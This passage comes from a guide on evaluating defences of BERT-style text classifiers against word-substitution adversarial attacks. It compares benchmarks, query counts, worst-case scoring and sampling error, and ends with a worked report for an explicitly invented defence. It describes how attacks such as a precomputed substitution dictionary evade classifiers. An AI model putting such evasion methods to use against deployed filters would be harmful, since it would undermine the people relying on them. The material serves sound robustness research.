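GAversary left the classifier with far fewer correct answers than BAE did, but it changed 21% of the words, compared with 13% for BAE. The paper acknowledges this trade-off and recommends GAversary when exposing weaknesses matters more than keeping the text realistic. Both attacks made some bad substitutions. In the paper's examples, GAversary replaced "the" with "per" and BAE replaced "powerful" with "short".

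It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the evolutionary search, but an experiment by Morris and colleagues suggests that search alone may matter less than it seems. They ran GeneticAttack's search and TextFooler's greedy search against BERT on MR under identical limits. With loose limits, the success rates were 95.0% for the genetic search and 91.1% for the greedy one. With strict limits, they were 12.0% and 10.6%. The genetic search used more than 40 times as many queries but raised the success rate by at most four points, whereas tightening the limits lowered it by about 80 points for both searches. A fair test of GAversary would hold it and BAE to the same maximum share of changed words and the same minimum similarity.

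The same applies to comparisons between an original model and a defended one. If an evaluator attacked an ordinary BERT with TextFooler and a defended BERT with TFAdjusted, the success rate on MR could fall from 86.6% to 10.6% even if the defence did nothing. Such an obvious mistake is unlikely, but smaller mismatches are easy to introduce. A designer may copy the undefended result from a paper that allowed more synonyms per word, or cut the query budget for the defended model because it runs slowly.

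Both models need the same limits on edits, similarity and queries. Within those limits, the attack may still need to change more words to succeed against a stronger model. This difference is a real result, so the evaluator should report the average share of words changed for each model.

### How two benchmarks set their limits

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, built a benchmark called TextDefender to put defences on an equal footing. (The lead author is yet another Li.) It compares 11 defences for BERT on 1,000 texts from each of two datasets, with these limits on every attack:

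- The sentence similarity must be at least 0.84.
- Each word has at most 50 substitutes.
- The attack may change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB, or about 13 and 21 words in texts of average length.
- The number of queries may not exceed 50 times the number of words, which is about 2,200 for an average AG News text and 10,400 for an average IMDB review.

The limits on substitutes and changed words were chosen by raising each until further increases barely helped the attacks. This makes the comparison between defences fair, but it doesn't ensure that the altered texts are valid.

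The table shows accuracy under attack, in per cent, for some of the defences. FreeLB++ is a form of adversarial training that shifts the word vectors in many small steps, with no cap on the total shift. TA-VAT is a related method that caps the total shift.

| Defence | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, TextBugger | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 10.3 |
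| Adversarial examples added to training data | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 19.0 |
| TA-VAT | 31.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 | 28.2 |
| SAFER | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 39.5 |
| RanMASK | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 22.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 45.3 |

On AG News, FreeLB++ came first under TextFooler and TextBugger but seventh of the 11 under BERT-Attack, where RanMASK led. Under TextFooler, RanMASK fell from third on AG News to seventh on IMDB, while SAFER rose from joint fifth to second. RanMASK may have dropped partly because Li and colleagues averaged across 100 masked copies on AG News but only 16 on IMDB.

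They also found that a defence gains an unfair advantage if its designer knows the attacker's list of synonyms. SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was 31.8% when attacker and defender used different lists, and 46.6% when they shared one. Sharing a list raised the accuracy of two other synonym-based defences by 11 and 16 points. A real defender can't choose the attacker's vocabulary, so the lower figures are the ones to report.

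In their 2025 benchmark, Wang and Lin used whole test sets instead of samples and covered more tasks and models, but they ran only two attacks, TextFooler and TextBugger, each with its own default limits.

Their rankings also change with the model. On MR, PGD training raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 3.94% to 12.85% but lowered DeBERTa's from 9.94% to 5.35%. The choice of attack matters as well. On SciTail, a set of science questions recast as sentence pairs, TA-VAT raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 44.45% to 52.21%, slightly above the 52.02% for training at a high temperature. Under TextBugger, TA-VAT scored 30.48%, below the undefended model's 32.22%, while high-temperature training scored 48.21%. (The doubt about blocked searches applies to that last figure.)

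The approach that won in 2021 did much worse in the newer benchmark. Wang and Lin ran FreeLB, the method behind FreeLB++, with a cap so loose that Li and colleagues had found it equivalent to having no cap. On SST-2, it raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.59% to only 8.57%. Wang and Lin used five steps where FreeLB++ had used 10 or 30, and their sentences were much shorter, so the results don't contradict each other. But a designer could make FreeLB look like a strong or weak competitor by choosing between these set-ups.

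### What a query count measures

Both benchmarks treat a high average number of queries as a sign of robustness. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) give good reason to doubt this in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, which compares attacks on an undefended BERT using 1,000 IMDB reviews.

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSO | 100.00% | 8.13% | 104,624 |
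| PWWS | 97.39% | 7.35% | 1,439 |
| TextFooler | 99.01% | 14.06% | 107 |
| E2A | 99.36% | 4.07% | 39 |
| Their own attack | 99.70% | 5.35% | 27 |

The model is the same in every row, yet the query counts differ by a factor of almost 4,000. A query count therefore depends on the attack as well as the model. A defence that doubles the number of queries TextFooler needs may make little difference to an attacker with a more efficient method. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) found that people could change a model's label with a handful of queries where algorithms might need thousands.

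Enhos and colleagues propose an attack that saves queries by building a dictionary of substitutions in advance. It attacks many reviews to find substitutions that tend to change the label, and gives each a score. Against a new review, it applies the highest-scoring substitutions first and then undoes any it didn't need. The title calls the attack "adaptive" because the scores change with its past successes, not because it takes a defence into account.

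The count of 27 queries excludes this preparation. The dictionary covers about 250,000 pairs of words. If scoring each pair took just one query, the preparation would add 250 queries per review for an attacker with 1,000 reviews, but almost none per review for an attacker with millions. An attacker can also build the dictionary on a similar model, without access to the target. With a dictionary built this way, the basic version of the attack succeeded on 97.73% of reviews with 31 queries each. An evaluator should therefore report preparation and live queries separately, and name the model used for each.

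Query counts from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same attack. TextFooler made 1,134 queries per IMDB review in Jin and colleagues' experiments, 488 in TextDefender and 107 here. GAversary's count of 92 also looks low and may leave some queries out, because the procedure its paper describes uses the model to help choose five substitutions for each of 20 starting texts before the evolution begins.

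The evaluator should base the query budget on how many queries the deployed system would allow, then choose an attack that works well within that budget. With 50 queries, TextFooler would fail on many reviews where the dictionary attack could still succeed. The evaluator should also repeat the test with a larger budget. On IMDB, TextFooler averaged 488 queries against undefended BERT and 1,493 against RanMASK, so a budget of 1,000 would cut off many more searches against RanMASK than against undefended BERT.

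Five English teachers checked 100 of the new attack's texts and assigned them the original label 95.6% of the time, much more often than in the studies above. They rated the texts' similarity to the originals at only 3.6 out of 5, so an altered review can read quite differently and still keep its label.

Enhos and colleagues also propose a defence that reverses substitutions found in the dictionary. They tested it on saved examples from attacks on the undefended model, so the evaluation was static. The defence did best against their own attack, with an F1 score of 99.4, but that attack used the same dictionary. An attacker who knew this could choose words outside the dictionary.

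### Scoring the worst case, text by text

As in the test of TextDefense, an evaluator should count a text as broken if any attack succeeds. Suppose attack A breaks 60 of 100 texts, attack B breaks 55, and 40 of the texts are on both lists. Together they break 60 + 55 − 40 = 75, so accuracy under attack is 25%. Reporting the attacks separately would give 40% and 45%, and neither describes an attacker who can try both. (For this count, texts that the model gets wrong before any attack are on both lists.)

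Worst-case accuracy can't be calculated from the separate accuracy figures for each attack; it requires the results for each text. If B had broken only texts that A also broke, worst-case accuracy would be 40%. If the two attacks had broken as few of the same texts as possible, it would be 0%. TextDefender's results on AG News show that FreeLB++ can score at most 41.8% in the worst case and RanMASK at most 37.9%, but not which of them scores higher.

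Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to at least 100 altered versions of each text at each degree of change. They scored a RoBERTa model in two ways. The average score is the share of versions the model labels correctly, and the worst-case score is the share of texts for which it labels every version correctly. The table gives the results, in per cent, for versions made by fixed rules without querying the model.

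| Degree of change | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| 0.05 | 90.1 | 35.5 |
| 0.1 | 84.5 | 13.5 |
| 0.2 | 73.5 | 2.1 |

Averaging the results over all versions of a text suits ordinary users who make accidental changes, while taking the worst result suits an attacker who can try every version. Invalid texts distort the worst-case score more, because a single version whose correct label has changed is enough to count the whole text as a failure. Human readers should check the examples before the evaluator combines the attacks. Chen and colleagues give more weight to small changes, which their annotators judged valid more often.

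### How many texts are enough

A sample of texts gives only an estimate. For accuracy p on n texts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For 80% accuracy on 100 texts, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.078, or about 8 percentage points either way. With 1,000 texts, it is 2.5 points.

Many published rankings depend on smaller gaps. In TextDefender's results for TextFooler on AG News, the defences ranked second, third and fourth scored 38.6%, 37.9% and 37.5%, each with a margin of error of about three points. Under BERT-Attack on IMDB, FreeLB++ scored 39.9% and SAFER 38.5%, although Li and colleagues describe FreeLB++ as ahead by a large margin under all attacks on that dataset.

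Testing two models on the same texts helps, because only the texts on which they differ affect the comparison. Suppose two models differ on 100 of 1,000 texts, and the defended model is right on 60 of those and the other model on 40. The defended model's accuracy is then two percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about two points. This margin doesn't cover the differences between training seeds described earlier, so the evaluator also needs to use several seeds.

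### A worked report for an invented defence

This example is invented, including the defence, CopyVote, and all the figures. CopyVote makes 25 copies of a review, replaces random words in each with synonyms, labels each copy with a BERT classifier, and returns the majority label. The evaluator attacks it with TextFooler and BERT-Attack on 1,000 one-sentence film reviews, and counts a review as broken if either attack succeeds. She has checked that extreme confidence scores aren't blocking the attacks' search. Except where noted in the table, she counts CopyVote as correct on a text if it returns the correct label for most of 100 fresh submissions of that text.

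| Test | Queries allowed per text | Original model | CopyVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | – | 92% | 90% |
| Static, early-stopped examples | 5,000, to the original | 12% | 78% |
| Static, far-boundary examples added | 5,000, to the original | 12% | 61% |
| Re-run attack, scored on its last draw | 5,000 | 12% | 20% |
| Re-run attack, scored on fresh draws | 5,000 | 12% | 72% |
| Tailored attack, fresh draws | 5,000 | – | 44% |
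| Tailored attack, right ten times out of ten | 5,000 | – | 31% |
| Strongest attack, larger budget | 20,000 | 10% | 42% |
| Worst case by text, fresh draws | All of the above | 10% | 39% |
| Limits in every attack | – | 20% of words, similarity 0.9, 50 substitutes per word | The same |

The clean accuracies support the claim that CopyVote lowers accuracy on ordinary reviews by about two points. The static result of 78% shows that most old examples no longer work, but not that CopyVote is the reason. When the evaluator retrained the original model with a new seed, it scored 46% on the same examples, so CopyVote accounts for at most 32 of the 66 points gained.

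For the far-boundary test, she continued each search until the original model gave the wrong label at least 90% probability. She counted a text as broken if either saved version worked. The drop to 61% shows that early stopping had hidden some of CopyVote's errors. The 61% figure is the better estimate for an attacker who has a copy of the original model and submits each text once.

The 20% from the attack's last draw applies to an attacker who can query CopyVote up to 5,000 times and needs only one error. The 72% is the result when someone submits the same texts again. It doesn't show that CopyVote resists attack, because the search stopped at the first unlucky vote.

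The tailored attack averages the classifier's scores over 20 draws for each candidate, and every draw counts towards the 5,000 queries. The evaluator can claim that CopyVote usually gives the right label on 44% of reviews after this attack. If the attacker may submit each finished text ten times, the attack fails on only 31% of reviews. Quadrupling the query budget lowers the 44% by only two points, which suggests that the attack wasn't limited by a shortage of queries.

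Her headline result should be the worst-case accuracy of 39%, with a margin of error of three points, compared with 10% for the original. Human readers then check a sample of the successful attacks on each model and find that one in ten changed the text's true label. Since the attacks broke 51% of all texts for CopyVote and 82% for the original, accuracy could be as high as 44% for CopyVote and 18% for the original. The defence therefore adds between 21 and 34 points, before sampling error, compared with 66 points on the static test alone.

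### Signs that a figure is missing

Some papers do not need every row. For example, a defence that makes no random choices does not need fresh draws. When a paper leaves out a figure that matters, readers can often tell from how it presents its results.

| What the paper shows | What is probably missing |
|---|---|
| The undefended model scores exactly 0% on the attacked texts | A re-run attack, since the test set contains only saved successes |
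| No query counts for the defended models | A re-run attack, or at least a statement of which model answered the queries |
| A detector or rewriter tested on examples from default settings | A far-boundary result |
| Only standard attacks from a toolkit | A tailored attack |
| One accuracy for a defence that makes random choices | Scoring on fresh draws and on repeated submissions |
| Success rates without clean accuracies | Accuracy under attack |
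| Undefended results copied from another paper | Proof that both models faced the same limits |
| An average over several attacks | The worst case by text |
| Differences of one or two points on a few hundred texts | A margin of error and several training seeds |
| Similarity scores but no human readers | A check that the labels still hold |
| Average confidence close to 100% | A re-run attack on recalibrated scores |
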